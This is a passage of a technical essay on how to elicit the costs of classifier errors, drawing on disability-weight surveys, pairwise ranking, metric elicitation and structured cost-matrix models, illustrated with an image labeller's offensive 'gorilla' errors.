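In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) asked the public instead. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 answered on a website. In the main question, respondents judged which of two people with different health problems was healthier. Interviewers asked each person 15 such questions, with descriptions of at most 35 words. The researchers analysed 379,492 answers about 220 health states, or about 16 for each of the 24,090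 possible pairs. People could answer the questions without any schooling, which 43 percent of the respondents in Bangladesh and 35 percent of those in Tanzania lacked.

The researchers used a Thurstone-type model to turn the answers into values, but these had no zero point and no fixed unit. To convert them into weights, they used a quantity question that some of the website's visitors answered about 30 of the states. Respondents compared a health programme that had saved 1,000 people from a quickly fatal illness with one that had saved a larger number from a lifelong but non-fatal condition, and said which had done more good. Someone who considers 5,000 cases of the condition as bad as 1,000 deaths gives it a weight of 0.2. The researchers then fitted a straight line between the comparison values and the log-odds of these weights, ln(w/(1 − w)), and used it to convert the values for all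 220 states.

The resulting weights ranged from 0.003 for an old, treated fracture to 0.756 for acute schizophrenia, a 250-fold difference. The mildest weights need some caution. In the version of the question that Haagsma and colleagues repeated in Europe, the larger number went only from 1,500 to 10,000, so the answers could directly test only weights between about 0.1 and 0.67. The 58 of 220 weights that were below 0.05 depend heavily on the line staying straight outside that range. The costs in the labelling example span a factor of 5,000, so a designer who copied this method would have to extend the line much further or ask about much larger numbers.

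### Later rounds and the trouble with the scale

Other researchers have repeated the surveys several times, and the comparisons worked well in both Europe and Japan. Haagsma and colleagues questioned 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden about 255 health states. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues questioned 37,318 people in Japan about 231 health states for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (2021). Of those who saw the same pair twice, 78 percent gave the same answer both times.

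The quantity questions did not produce a usable scale. In Europe, raising the number of people saved from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who preferred the second programme by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. In Japan, the choices were close to 50/50 however severe the condition was. Both teams therefore used the 2010 results to set their scale. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) did the same in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, which combined the European answers with the original ones. The scale of all these weights therefore comes from visitors to one website in 2010 and 2011, when 93 percent of its respondents had higher education.

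Some studies do without the quantity questions. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) added "full health" and "being dead" to the states that people compared. This gives the scale two fixed ends, but nearly everyone will agree that being dead is worse than having mild anaemia, so only comparisons with the most severe states can be used to estimate how far away death is. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024), the most recent Dutch survey, with 3,994 respondents, used paired comparisons and placed the results on the 0-to-1 scale with a flexible curve. Haagsma and colleagues had used such a curve to match the European results to the 2010 weights.

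The failures in Europe and Japan are discouraging, but they don't settle whether the method would work for labelling errors. Those respondents had to weigh thousands of cases of illness against a thousand deaths, and each question offered a single random number. A search that uses more familiar harms and adjusts the number for each respondent might work better. A designer should test it on a few dozen people before relying on it.

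### How far people agreed, and what critics objected to

The 2010 surveys agreed closely. Each survey's values correlated with the pooled values at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The pooled data include each survey's own answers, which raises these figures somewhat. In Europe, the correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Salomon and colleagues concluded that people in very different cultures largely agree on which health problems are worse.

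A high correlation can hide large differences in the ratios, though. The Japanese weights had a correlation of 0.88 with the global ones, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan, 13 times its global weight of 0.006. In a cost matrix, a difference that size would change a refusal threshold by a factor of 13, so a designer should compare respondent groups' costs directly and not rely on correlations.

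Critics also objected to the descriptions. In 2010, complete hearing loss had a weight of only 0.033, and its description didn't mention social isolation. When the researchers added that for the 2013 version, the weight rose to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The researchers had acknowledged this limitation from the start, and they revised 30 descriptions in response to the criticism. Anyone describing a labelling error must also choose what to mention. In the gorilla example, "the app gives a photo the wrong animal label" and "the app calls a Black man a gorilla" could describe the same event, but respondents would surely judge them very differently.

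Critics also dispute the word "healthier", which they say has no clear meaning when the two people have quite different problems, such as blindness and pain. Salomon and colleagues chose it to leave out things like insurance and family support, which also determine how much an illness affects a person's whole life. They suggest that this narrower question may be one reason the countries agreed so well. It may also partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the earlier version to about 0.20. A designer who asks which labelling error is worse is asking about all the consequences of each error, so agreement may well be lower than in the health surveys.

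Even with this many answers, some results were in the wrong order. Nomura and colleagues looked at 28 conditions with several levels of severity and found inconsistencies in four of them. A moderate infection, for example, had a higher weight (0.424) than a severe one (0.242). A designer can do this kind of check with little effort by including a few pairs of errors for which the right order is obvious.

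### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Sorting n errors from mildest to worst takes about n log₂ n pairwise comparisons if respondents make no mistakes, or nearly 10,000 for 1,000 errors. Measuring each error against a common standard with five quantity questions would take about 5,000 answers and would give the errors' costs as well as their order. If respondents can answer quantity questions sensibly, there is little reason to rank all the errors by comparing pairs.

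Ranking errors takes far fewer comparisons when the errors have a known structure. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item is a point in d-dimensional space and that people rank items by their distance from an unknown point. Their model also covers ranking by a weighted sum of d attributes, like the one for danger, insult and expense. It allows only about n^(2d)/(2^d × d!) orders of n items, instead of n factorial. Their procedure adds the items one at a time and skips every comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. The average number of questions grows in proportion to d log n.

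With five attributes and the 999,000 error types of a 1,000-label system, the minimum is about 190 comparisons, compared with 18.5 million for an unstructured ranking. In simulations with 100 items, the procedure never needed more than twice the minimum. This reduction depends on choosing each question based on earlier answers, since randomly chosen questions would have to cover almost every pair. The procedure also requires the designer to know where each error lies in the space, which for five attributes means having the 5 million scores that made attributes so laborious.

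If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, even when a question is repeated, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)² and a further logarithmic factor. At the 15 percent slip rate estimated from the European survey, the first factor is only about 2, but at 45 percent it is 100. Repeating a question works if different people answer it, but a single respondent may give the same wrong answer every time, and then no procedure can be sure of recovering the exact order. To compare two items a and b in that case, Jamieson and Nowak ask about other items that probably lie between them. If a respondent says that a is milder than k and k is milder than b, that counts as a vote for a being milder than b.

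They tested this version on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. Using a two-dimensional map of the sounds, it queried 14.5 percent of the pairs, and its rankings contradicted people's judgments on 31 percent of the pairs. The map contradicted the judgments on 23 percent, so most of the mistakes came from the map or from inconsistent judgments. But 14.5 percent of the pairs is about 700 questions for each ranking, at least as many as ordinary sorting needs for 100 items when every answer is right. The method would save questions only on longer lists.

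A designer may want to find only the worst errors, to ask about them in more detail. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) gives bounds on the number of comparisons this takes, without relying on the Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model. An error's score is the chance that it is judged worse than another error picked at random. With randomly chosen pairs, finding the top k of n errors takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n divided by the square of the gap between the scores of errors k and k + 1, so a gap of 0.01 requires 100 times as many comparisons as a gap of 0.1. Choosing pairs based on earlier answers can reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of up to about n, but separating errors with close scores still takes many. The designer loses little by leaving two errors unordered if their scores are close because they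 are about equally bad. If the scores are close because people disagree, more comparisons will only measure that disagreement more precisely.

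## Comparing whole classifiers

A designer can also show a respondent the confusion matrices of two complete classifiers and ask which classifier the respondent would rather use. After enough choices, the designer can work out the costs the respondent assigns to different errors. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) call this metric elicitation in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. They chose comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate something on an absolute scale.

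### One best threshold for each cost ratio

The first version of the method handles two labels. Suppose a program gives each patient a probability of cancer and flags everyone above some threshold. Each threshold gives a different classifier with its own confusion matrix. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cancers but increases false alarms. If a missed cancer costs C_FN and a false alarm costs C_FP, the total cost is lowest at a threshold of C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), the same formula as for the treatment threshold. So the threshold a respondent prefers gives the cost ratio.

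To find that threshold, the designer relies on the fact that preferences along the range have a single peak. Suppose the threshold is t and the designer raises it very slightly. The program stops flagging the patients whose probability is about t. A fraction t of them have cancer, and the program now misses them. The other 1 − t are healthy, and each is one false alarm fewer. The change is an improvement if

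(1 − t) × C_FP > t × C_FN

This holds for every t below the best threshold and for none above it. As the threshold rises from 0 to 100 percent, the respondent therefore likes each classifier more than the previous one up to the best threshold, and less after it. A respondent who prefers the classifier at 25 percent to the one at 50 percent must have a best threshold below 50 percent.

The argument holds only if the probabilities are accurate and there are some patients at every level of probability. With a small test set, neighbouring thresholds can produce identical confusion matrices, leaving no difference to compare.

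### A search in five rounds

Each round of the search uses five evenly spaced thresholds from the current range: the two ends, the middle and the two quarter points. The respondent compares each neighbouring pair, and these four comparisons show which of the five is best. If the middle one is best, the search keeps the middle half of the range. Otherwise it keeps the lower or upper half that contains the best one.

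Take an invented group of 16,000 patients whose probabilities of cancer are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and a respondent for whom a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which makes 10 percent the best threshold. The first round offers these classifiers:

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 25% | 500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
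| 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 75% | 4,500 | 500 | 41,000 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 0 | 72,000 |

The respondent sees only the two middle columns, prefers flagging everybody, and so narrows the range to between 0 and 50 percent. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search continues until the range is less than 5 percentage points wide:

| Round | Range at the start | Best of the five | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
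| 1 | 0–100% | 0% | 0–50% |
| 2 | 0–50% | 12.5% | 0–25% |
| 3 | 0–25% | 12.5% | 6.3–18.8% |
| 4 | 6.3–18.8% | 9.4% | 6.3–12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3–12.5% | 9.4% | 7.8–10.9% |

The result is the midpoint of the last range, 9.4 percent, which implies a ratio of 9.7. The full range implies ratios from 8.1 to 11.8, which include the true ratio of 9.

The search took 20 comparisons. Hiranandani (2021) notes in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* that three comparisons per round are enough. If the respondent makes no mistakes, two will do, because comparing the middle classifier with the one at each quarter point shows which half to keep. The extra answers mainly help to check consistency.

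The comparisons get harder as the range narrows. In the last round, the respondent chooses between 70 missed cancers with 6,570 false alarms and 96 missed cancers with 6,346 false alarms, whose total costs differ by only about 0.1 percent. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by assuming that respondents may answer wrongly whenever two classifiers are nearly equally good. They prove that the resulting error in the weights grows at most with the square root of the smallest difference that respondents can reliably detect. A wrong answer in the last round does little harm if the designer only wants to choose a threshold for this program, since the neighbouring thresholds are almost as good. It matters more if the designer will use the ratio elsewhere.

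The two classifiers in that last choice share most of their errors, so the respondent is deciding whether 26 missed cancers are worse than 224 false alarms. A designer can ask the same kind of question directly about two single errors, which takes only one answer per halving. Comparing whole classifiers therefore saves no questions when there are two labels. Its advantage is that the numbers come from classifiers the designer could build, so respondents face trade-offs that exist.

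Both kinds of question assume that a classifier's total harm is the sum of the harms from its individual errors. Hiranandani and colleagues also handle some measures that aren't sums, such as the F-score, a ratio often used when one label is rare. For these, they have to search for the worst classifier as well as the best. All their tests used simulated respondents.

### Ten people and a cancer test

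Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, report the first study on people. They fitted a simple model to half of a set of 699 breast-cancer samples and used the other half to calculate the confusion matrices. Ten subjects then compared classifiers on a website, which showed each classifier's matrix as a flow chart and a bar chart with numbers per 100 patients. The subjects were aged 25 to 28 and had all done graduate study. Five said they knew nothing about healthcare, two had some knowledge and three did not answer.

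The website ran the search to a tolerance of 0.05 and then, without telling the subjects, showed them 15 more comparisons to test the result. The table converts the elicited weights into cost ratios. Its third column gives the ratios that the search's final range still allowed.

| Subjects | A missed cancer, in false alarms | Ratios still possible | Test choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 20–63 | 87%, 100% |
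| 3 | 7.0 | 6.1–8.1 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.4–7.0 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9–2.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7–1.9 | 87% |

The elicited weights predicted 136 of the 150 test choices, or about 91 percent. Ali and colleagues note that they had no baseline to compare this with, but we can work out a rough one from how the test pairs were chosen. According to Hiranandani's thesis, which describes the same ten subjects, the pairs were random points from a circle inside the region of achievable confusion matrices. In about half of such pairs, one classifier misses fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms, so anyone who dislikes both errors will pick it, whatever the ratio of the two errors' costs. In the other half, that ratio matters only if the trade-off is close.

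If the points were spread evenly around the circle, treating the two errors as equally bad would agree with the ten elicited metrics on about 81 percent of pairs, and always choosing the classifier that misses fewer cancers would agree with them on about 94 percent. The second rule might therefore have predicted the subjects' choices about as well as the elicited weights did. The study shows that people can do the task and answer fairly consistently, but the test was too easy to show that the ratios are right. A better test would have used pairs of classifiers from the trade-off curve itself, where fewer missed cancers always mean more false alarms.

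The tolerance is a problem for large ratios. A range of 3 percentage points hardly matters at a threshold of 36 percent, but at 3 percent it leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of three. Any ratio above 63 falls in the lowest range, from 0 to 3.1 percent, and comes out as 63. Someone who considers a missed cancer a thousand times as bad as a false alarm would get the same result as someone who considers it 70 times as bad.

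A designer could fix this by spacing the thresholds evenly on a logarithmic scale of the cost ratio. Five rounds would then narrow a range from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1 down to a factor of about 1.5, wherever the respondent's ratio lies. The test set would also have to be much larger, since about 350 patients are too few to distinguish thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The display would need more precise numbers too. Hiranandani found that rounding to whole patients per 100 sometimes made the missed cancers equal in both matrices, which left only the false alarms to compare, and recommends showing numbers per 10,000 or more.

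The interviews afterwards are some of the best evidence for asking people to compare classifiers instead of estimating cost ratios. All ten subjects said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, and they agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier. They also said they lacked information about the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, and the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Each subject had to imagine these details, which may account for some of the spread in their ratios, from 1.8 to 31. An average of the ten ratios would still depend on what the subjects imagined.

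Nobody seems to have published a later test of metric elicitation on people. The extensions from 2025 and 2026 described below used simulated respondents.

### Many labels

With more than two labels, a designer has to choose between a short method that ignores most of the cost matrix and a long one that covers it. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, by Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, describes both.

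The short method gives each label one weight, for how much it matters to recognise things of that kind correctly. It compares the first label with each of the others in turn, using classifiers that only ever output one of those two labels. Each pair of labels is then like the cancer example, and K labels need K − 1 searches:

comparisons = 4 × (K − 1) × log₂(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

Here ε is the tolerance. The long method finds a weight for every error type. It adjusts one direction in the space of costs at a time while holding the rest fixed, and goes through all of them twice. There are K² − K error types and one fewer ratios between them, so

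comparisons = 8 × (K² − K − 1) × log₂(π/2ε), again rounding the logarithm up

The paper's simulations with three and four labels used these numbers of comparisons at a tolerance of 0.01 and recovered the weights to within about 0.01. The other rows below apply the same formulas to the seven labels of the skin-lesion systems and to 1,000 labels.

| Labels | Weights on class accuracies | Full cost matrix |
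|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 320 |
| 4 | 84 | 704 |
| 7 | 168 | 2,624 |
| 1,000 | 28,000 | 64 million |

At 20 seconds per comparison, the short method would take about 155 hours for 1,000 labels, which a company could manage. But for a given image, it penalises every wrong label equally. If a classifier fails to recognise a person, it loses the same number of points whether it outputs "statue" or "gorilla". The only way to protect people from being labelled "gorilla" is to give "person" a very high weight, which also raises the penalty for every other wrong label a person might get. If "person" has 200 times the weight of the other labels, the system will label a statue "person" whenever it estimates more than about a 0.5 percent chance that the statue is a person. Hiranandani and colleagues say that people often judge a classifier only by whether it is right, particularly when there are many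 labels. That may be true, but assuming it leaves out the problem that Google Photos had, where one wrong label was much worse than others.

Real data also made the short method less precise. Using 78,823 vehicle recordings with three labels, the researchers simulated 100 respondents with random weights. They recovered all 100 sets of weights, but only to within 0.12 per weight. The weights add up to 1, so an error of that size could turn 0.2 into 0.08 or 0.32. The search tends to get stuck when the test data contain no confusion matrix close enough to the one required, and it worked better with more data.

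The long method distinguishes between wrong labels, but its 64 million comparisons would take about 178 person-years at 20 seconds each, whereas rating every entry once would take 2,800 hours. The answer might still be useless, because the error bound grows with the square root of the number of error types. With 999,000 error types and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is roughly 10, while the weight vector being estimated has length 1.

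The classifiers being compared would also be unusual. To ensure that every comparison is possible, the method starts from a classifier that guesses at random and uses only confusion matrices within a fixed distance of that classifier's matrix. With 1,000 equally common labels, random guessing makes each type of error about once per million pictures. Error rates can't be negative, so the distance can be at most one in a million. A respondent would have to choose between two nearly random classifiers whose error rates differ by at most two per million pictures in any cell of the table. With four labels, the maximum distance is about 6 percent, which people might notice.

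### Reading a million cells

If a designer used ordinary, accurate classifiers instead, respondents would struggle to compare their confusion matrices. A table for 1,000 labels has a million cells, which would take 278 hours to read at one second per cell. But the best of the ImageNet models mentioned earlier made about 4,150 errors, so at most that many of its 999,000 error cells contain anything, usually a 1. Two such models could still differ in as many as 8,300 cells. Comparing them at three seconds per cell would take nearly seven hours, and the respondent would then have to add up thousands of small harms in their head.

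I expect most people would give up and look only at the total number of errors, or at the two or three worst ones. The designer would learn little from either about the rest of the matrix. Even with two labels, subjects in the cancer study had trouble with some of the questions that tested their understanding of the charts. After a few rounds they tended to ignore the bar chart, and some looked only at the missed cancers and false alarms.

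Other displays can make some of this information easier to see. *MLMC* (2025) describes a tool for comparing classifiers without confusion matrices. Six users with a background in computer science tried it. In one example, sorting the labels by performance revealed ten that the classifier never recognised correctly. This would help a designer find weak labels, but a score per label again does not show which wrong label the system gave instead.

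Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a company could avoid the tables by giving different groups of users different classifiers and seeing which group is happier. Users would then experience the errors instead of reading about them. But a company usually measures something like how much people use the app, and an insulting error that one user in a million sees would hardly change the average.

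### Adding money and speed

People who choose a classifier also care about properties that a confusion matrix doesn't include, such as price and response time. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extended the short method to these properties. Each property gets a weight, and the respondent's choices show how much accuracy on the first label they would give up for, say, a faster answer. This could give a designer the exchange rate needed to weigh labelling errors against money.

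In simulations with a tolerance of 0.001, the method took 120 comparisons for two labels and two extra properties, and 200 for three of each. It recovered the weights almost exactly, but the researchers had set the trade-off between accuracy and the other properties to a quarter of an ellipse and given the method that shape. With real classifiers, a designer would first have to find the curve. The extension builds on class accuracies, so it too treats all wrong labels for the same object as equally bad. Bhateja and colleagues list this as something to fix. They also warn against asking the wrong person, such as an employee with a deadline who may prefer a fast, expensive classifier when the employer pays for it.

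### Classifiers that return several labels

A system that cannot tell two terriers apart can answer "Norfolk or Norwich terrier" instead of guessing or refusing to answer. How often it should do so depends on how much users dislike vague answers. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes a way to find this out.

They describe a user by a single number, θ, between 1 and 3. An answer with n labels scores 0 if the true label is not among them, and otherwise

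score = (θ × (n − 1) + 1) / n²

A single correct label always scores 1, and a correct pair scores (θ + 1)/4. When θ = 1, a correct pair scores 0.5, the same as a random guess between its two labels would score on average. When θ = 3, it scores 1, the same as the right label alone, so the system would have no reason to name just one. In Russell's example, the dog has a 70 percent probability of being a Norfolk terrier, so naming only that breed has an expected score of 0.7. The pair scores 0.6 for a user with θ = 1.4 and 0.8 for one with θ = 2.2, so only the second user should get both names.

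The search halves the range of θ in each round. The first midpoint is 2, where a correct pair scores 0.75. The designer needs a set of pictures on which a precise classifier and a cautious one would tie at that value. For example, out of 100 pictures, the precise classifier might label 80 correctly and score 80, while the cautious one gives the right label alone on 65 and a correct pair on 20, and scores 65 + 20 × 0.75 = 80. A user's θ is above 2 if they prefer the cautious classifier and below 2 if they prefer the precise one.

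Lopes de Souza and colleagues think that tables of such percentages would be hard for non-experts to judge, so their main procedure shows examples instead. It draws cases at random and keeps those that bring the tie closer to the midpoint, until it is within 0.05. The user then sees these cases with both classifiers' answers and says which classifier is better. In tests on six datasets with a simulated user (θ = 1.4), the procedure needed between 4 and 12 examples per round and between 32 and 42 over five rounds, and it approached the correct value each time. The researchers leave tests on real people for future work.

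Showing a dozen examples is a more promising way to present a classifier than a table with a million cells, but it works here because all the errors count the same. If one error is 1,000 times as bad as another, a fair comparison needs about 1,000 of the milder ones, and a dozen examples are too few to test any ratio above 11 to 1.

The score also depends only on how many labels an answer contains. In a photo app, the answer "person or gorilla" for a picture of a person counts as correct under the formula, though it would insult the person almost as much as "gorilla" alone. Lopes de Souza and colleagues acknowledge that users may care which labels appear together, and that when some errors could be catastrophic, the designer would have to ask about particular sets of labels. With 1,000 labels there are 499,500 possible pairs, before counting larger sets.

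## Extending a few answers to the whole cost matrix

A 1,000-label system has 999,000 error costs, and the decision rule needs all of them, but respondents can answer only a few thousand questions. The designer has to fill in the remaining costs by assuming some pattern, for instance that all errors of a certain kind cost the same. Stronger assumptions reduce the number of costs people have to supply.

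| Assumption | Numbers needed for 1,000 labels | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| None, every cost is separate | 999,000 | 2,800 hours |
| Low-rank matrix of rank 10 | 20,000 | 56 hours |
| 20 groups of labels | 400 | 1.1 hours |
| Two groups of labels | 4 | 40 seconds |
| Distance in a taxonomy | 1 | 10 seconds |

These times are minimums. Sorting the labels into groups adds nearly three hours at 10 seconds per label, and fitting a low-rank matrix takes more answers than the matrix has parameters because people's answers are noisy.

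### Groups of labels

With 20 groups, the designer asks for 400 costs, one for each ordered pair of groups, including each group paired with itself. If each group has 50 labels, one answer fills in about 2,500 entries. The cost can depend on the direction of the error, such as 1,000 for labeling a person as an ape and 5 for labeling an ape as a person. Two groups need only four costs, as in Hartnett and colleagues' split into sensitive and insensitive labels. They point out that a very high cost for missing a sensitive label would make their classifier, which cannot refuse to answer, choose a sensitive label every time.

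Designers have to group categories by the consequences of errors. Suppose a designer puts four kinds of ape in a group with 46 other mammals. Calling a person an ape costs 1,000, while calling a person a dog or a cow costs 10. If the system uses the group's average cost, about 89, and refusing to answer costs 2, it accepts any label in the group when the chance that the subject is a person is below 2.2 percent. That threshold is eleven times too high for "gorilla" and nine times too low for "dog". Giving the apes their own group fixes both problems.

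Within a group, mistaking one category for another has the same cost in either direction. This is acceptable for terrier breeds, but a group called "fungi" would make calling an edible mushroom a death cap as bad as calling a death cap edible. Poisonous and edible mushrooms therefore need separate groups, however similar they look.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, whose rule counts an error as severe if it crosses the line between benign and malignant, show what can go wrong when the two directions count the same. They added two small models to a skin-lesion classifier. One predicts whether the classifier has made an error, and the other predicts whether the error is severe. If both say yes, the system switches to the likeliest label on the other side of the line. On 1,512 test images, severe errors fell by 34 percent, from 220 to 145, but the two directions changed very differently:

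| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |

The system raised 78 fewer false alarms and missed three more cancers. If missing a cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm, these changes made the system worse. The same method did better on prostate tissue, where missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52. A designer with separate costs for missed cancers and false alarms could have distinguished the two results.

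### Distance in a taxonomy

A taxonomy arranges categories in a tree, with terriers under dogs and dogs under mammals. WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet took its categories, contains such a tree. If the cost of an error grows with the distance in the tree between the correct label and the predicted one, the designer needs only one answer: how many refusals are as bad as an error at a given distance.

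According to *Hier-COS* (2025), researchers who grade classifiers commonly measure the severity of a mistake by the lowest common ancestor, the smallest category that contains both the true and the predicted label. The paper also describes a problem with averaging this severity over mistakes only. If a classifier makes ten extra mistakes that confuse one terrier breed with another, its average improves because those mistakes are mild, even though its users are worse off.

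The right tree depends on what the system is for. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) gives the example of a house cat that a system might call a jaguar or a dog. "Dog" may be the worse answer for work with DNA, because jaguars are closer relatives of cats, but "jaguar" is probably worse for a trail camera that alerts animal control. Lanus and colleagues therefore let the designer change the tree and weight its branches.

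The branches need weights because counting them gives too narrow a range of costs. Two terriers with the same parent category are two steps apart. If the longest route in the tree has 20 steps, the worst error costs only ten times as much as the mildest, whereas the costs in the earlier examples differ by a factor of 5,000.

However, no choice of tree or weights can reproduce the costs in the gorilla case. Suppose that confusing a person with a bridge costs 3, confusing a gorilla with a bridge also costs 3, and confusing a person with a gorilla costs 1,000. If costs were distances, the distance from "person" to "gorilla" could be at most 6, the length of the route through "bridge". For it to be 1,000, at least one of the two harmless mistakes would have to cost 500 or more, or at least 1,000 under the common-ancestor measure. The same argument rules out any other true distance, including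 one based on how similar things look.

A tree based on biology would assign a low cost to labeling a person as a gorilla, because humans and gorillas belong to the same family. WordNet lists "person" directly under "organism", away from the apes, but a tree based on WordNet would still assign this error no higher a cost than labeling a person as a goldfish.

Distances are also symmetric. Lanus and colleagues offer two scores that can depend on the direction of the error, but only when one label is higher up the tree than the other, as with "dog" and "terrier". Two labels at the bottom of the tree, such as two species of mushroom, still get the same score in both directions.

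The assumption that confusing similar things does little harm is most dangerous for the system's most common errors. Classifiers mainly confuse things that look alike, so a designer who relies on similarity gives the lowest costs to the most frequent errors. This matters little if the worst consequence is a wrong aircraft model. *H²EDL* (2026) reports that when a classifier using a taxonomy of aircraft was wrong, it still named the right manufacturer 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for an ordinary classifier of about the same accuracy. For mushrooms, the designer would have to check the look-alikes one by one, because a poisonous species can resemble an edible one.

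### Low-rank matrices

A low-rank matrix gives each label two short lists of numbers, one for when it is the true label and one for when it is the output. With rank 10, each list has ten numbers, and the cost of an error is

c(i,j) = uᵢ · vⱼ = uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + uᵢ₁₀vⱼ₁₀

For 1,000 labels this takes 2 × 10 × 1,000 = 20,000 numbers. The costs can be asymmetric because each label has different numbers in its two roles. The products of attribute scores described earlier have the same form, but here a program finds the numbers that best fit the respondents' answers, so nobody has to name the attributes.

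The zeros for correct answers don't fit this pattern, so the designer should leave them out of the calculation and fill them in afterwards. Even the simplest cost matrix, with 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer, has rank 1,000 if the zeros are included.

Isolated, very costly errors are harder to deal with. Suppose people have said that calling a person a bridge, a terrier a gorilla and a terrier a bridge each cost 3. A matrix of rank 1 then has to satisfy

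c(person, gorilla) = c(person, bridge) × c(terrier, gorilla) / c(terrier, bridge) = 3 × 3 / 3 = 3

when the true cost is 1,000. A higher rank allows the right answer but does not supply it. The program needs at least a few answers about people and apes to discover that those errors are different. If there are five labels for people and ten for apes, they form 50 entries, and a random sample of 20,000 entries would include one of them on average. One surprising answer could be a slip, and it wouldn't show which other errors are similar.

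Each block of unusual errors, such as labeling people as apes or poisonous mushrooms as edible, also uses about one of the ten dimensions. A rank-10 matrix can therefore represent roughly nine such blocks plus an ordinary level of cost. A designer who already knows where the blocks are would do better to make them groups and ask about them directly.

### What people's judgments of similarity show

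The THINGS project, a large study of how people perceive objects, gives the best evidence that a model can learn the relations between many pairs from a small share of the possible judgments. Participants saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes that this task does not depend on participants interpreting a rating scale the same way.

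*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million judgments by 12,340 people about sets of three objects. The 1,854 objects allow 1.06 billion such sets, so people judged about 0.44 percent of them. A model fitted to most of these judgments describes each object with 66 numbers, such as how animal-related or plant-related it is. It correctly predicts 64.1 percent of people's choices in judgments it was not fitted to. Guessing would get 33.3 percent, and because people disagree with each other, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't get more than about 68 percent.

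The 0.44 percent figure makes the result look more impressive than it is for a cost matrix, which consists of pairs. Each set of three contains three pairs, and 1,854 objects form only 1.7 million pairs, so the average pair appeared about eight times. An earlier model was just as accurate with 1.46 million judgments, but the average pair still appeared two or three times. With that many answers, a designer could rate all 999,000 errors directly.

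*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a stricter test of an early version of the model. The researchers chose 48 objects, removed every judgment in which two of them appeared together, and fitted the model again. It then predicted 59.2 percent of people's choices among those 48 objects. So a model can extend judgments of similarity to pairs missing from its data, at least when the objects have appeared in other combinations.

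A designer could reuse these descriptions of objects and learn only how they combine into costs. This would take one number for each pairing of a feature of the true object with a feature of the output label, or 66 × 66 = 4,356 numbers, about a fifth of what the rank-10 matrix needs. The costs could be asymmetric, but objects with the same features would have the same costs. A death cap and an edible mushroom may well get nearly the same 66 numbers, because people were judging pictures and had no reason to think about poison.

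### Training on cases where similarity misleads

Recent work on political opinions deals with a closely related problem. Programs often compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that these embeddings can be very poor at predicting which statements a person would agree with.

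A language model rewrote each of 875 statements from online discussions in two ways. One version kept the opinion and changed the wording. The other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion, for example by changing "legal" to "illegal". The best of four embeddings placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original than the reversed version only 48.3 percent of the time, and the worst did so 6.3 percent of the time.

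Blair and colleagues then trained the best embedding on artificial examples of the same kind. Its score on the rewritten statements rose to 80.0 percent, and its accuracy at predicting people's real preferences rose from 65.2 to 68.6 percent. The researchers raised accuracy on real preferences more, to 77.6 percent, by using people's votes on a particular topic to find the 20 combinations of the original embedding's numbers that mattered most for that topic. With about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic, this method was already more accurate than training on the artificial examples.

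A model of costs could make a similar mistake with "person" and "gorilla", so a designer should include questions about look-alikes that are costly to confuse. But asking only about such pairs could backfire. Blair and colleagues stopped their training early because the embedding would otherwise have started to count similar wording against a statement. Likewise, a model of costs trained only on costly look-alikes might assign a high cost to confusing two terriers.

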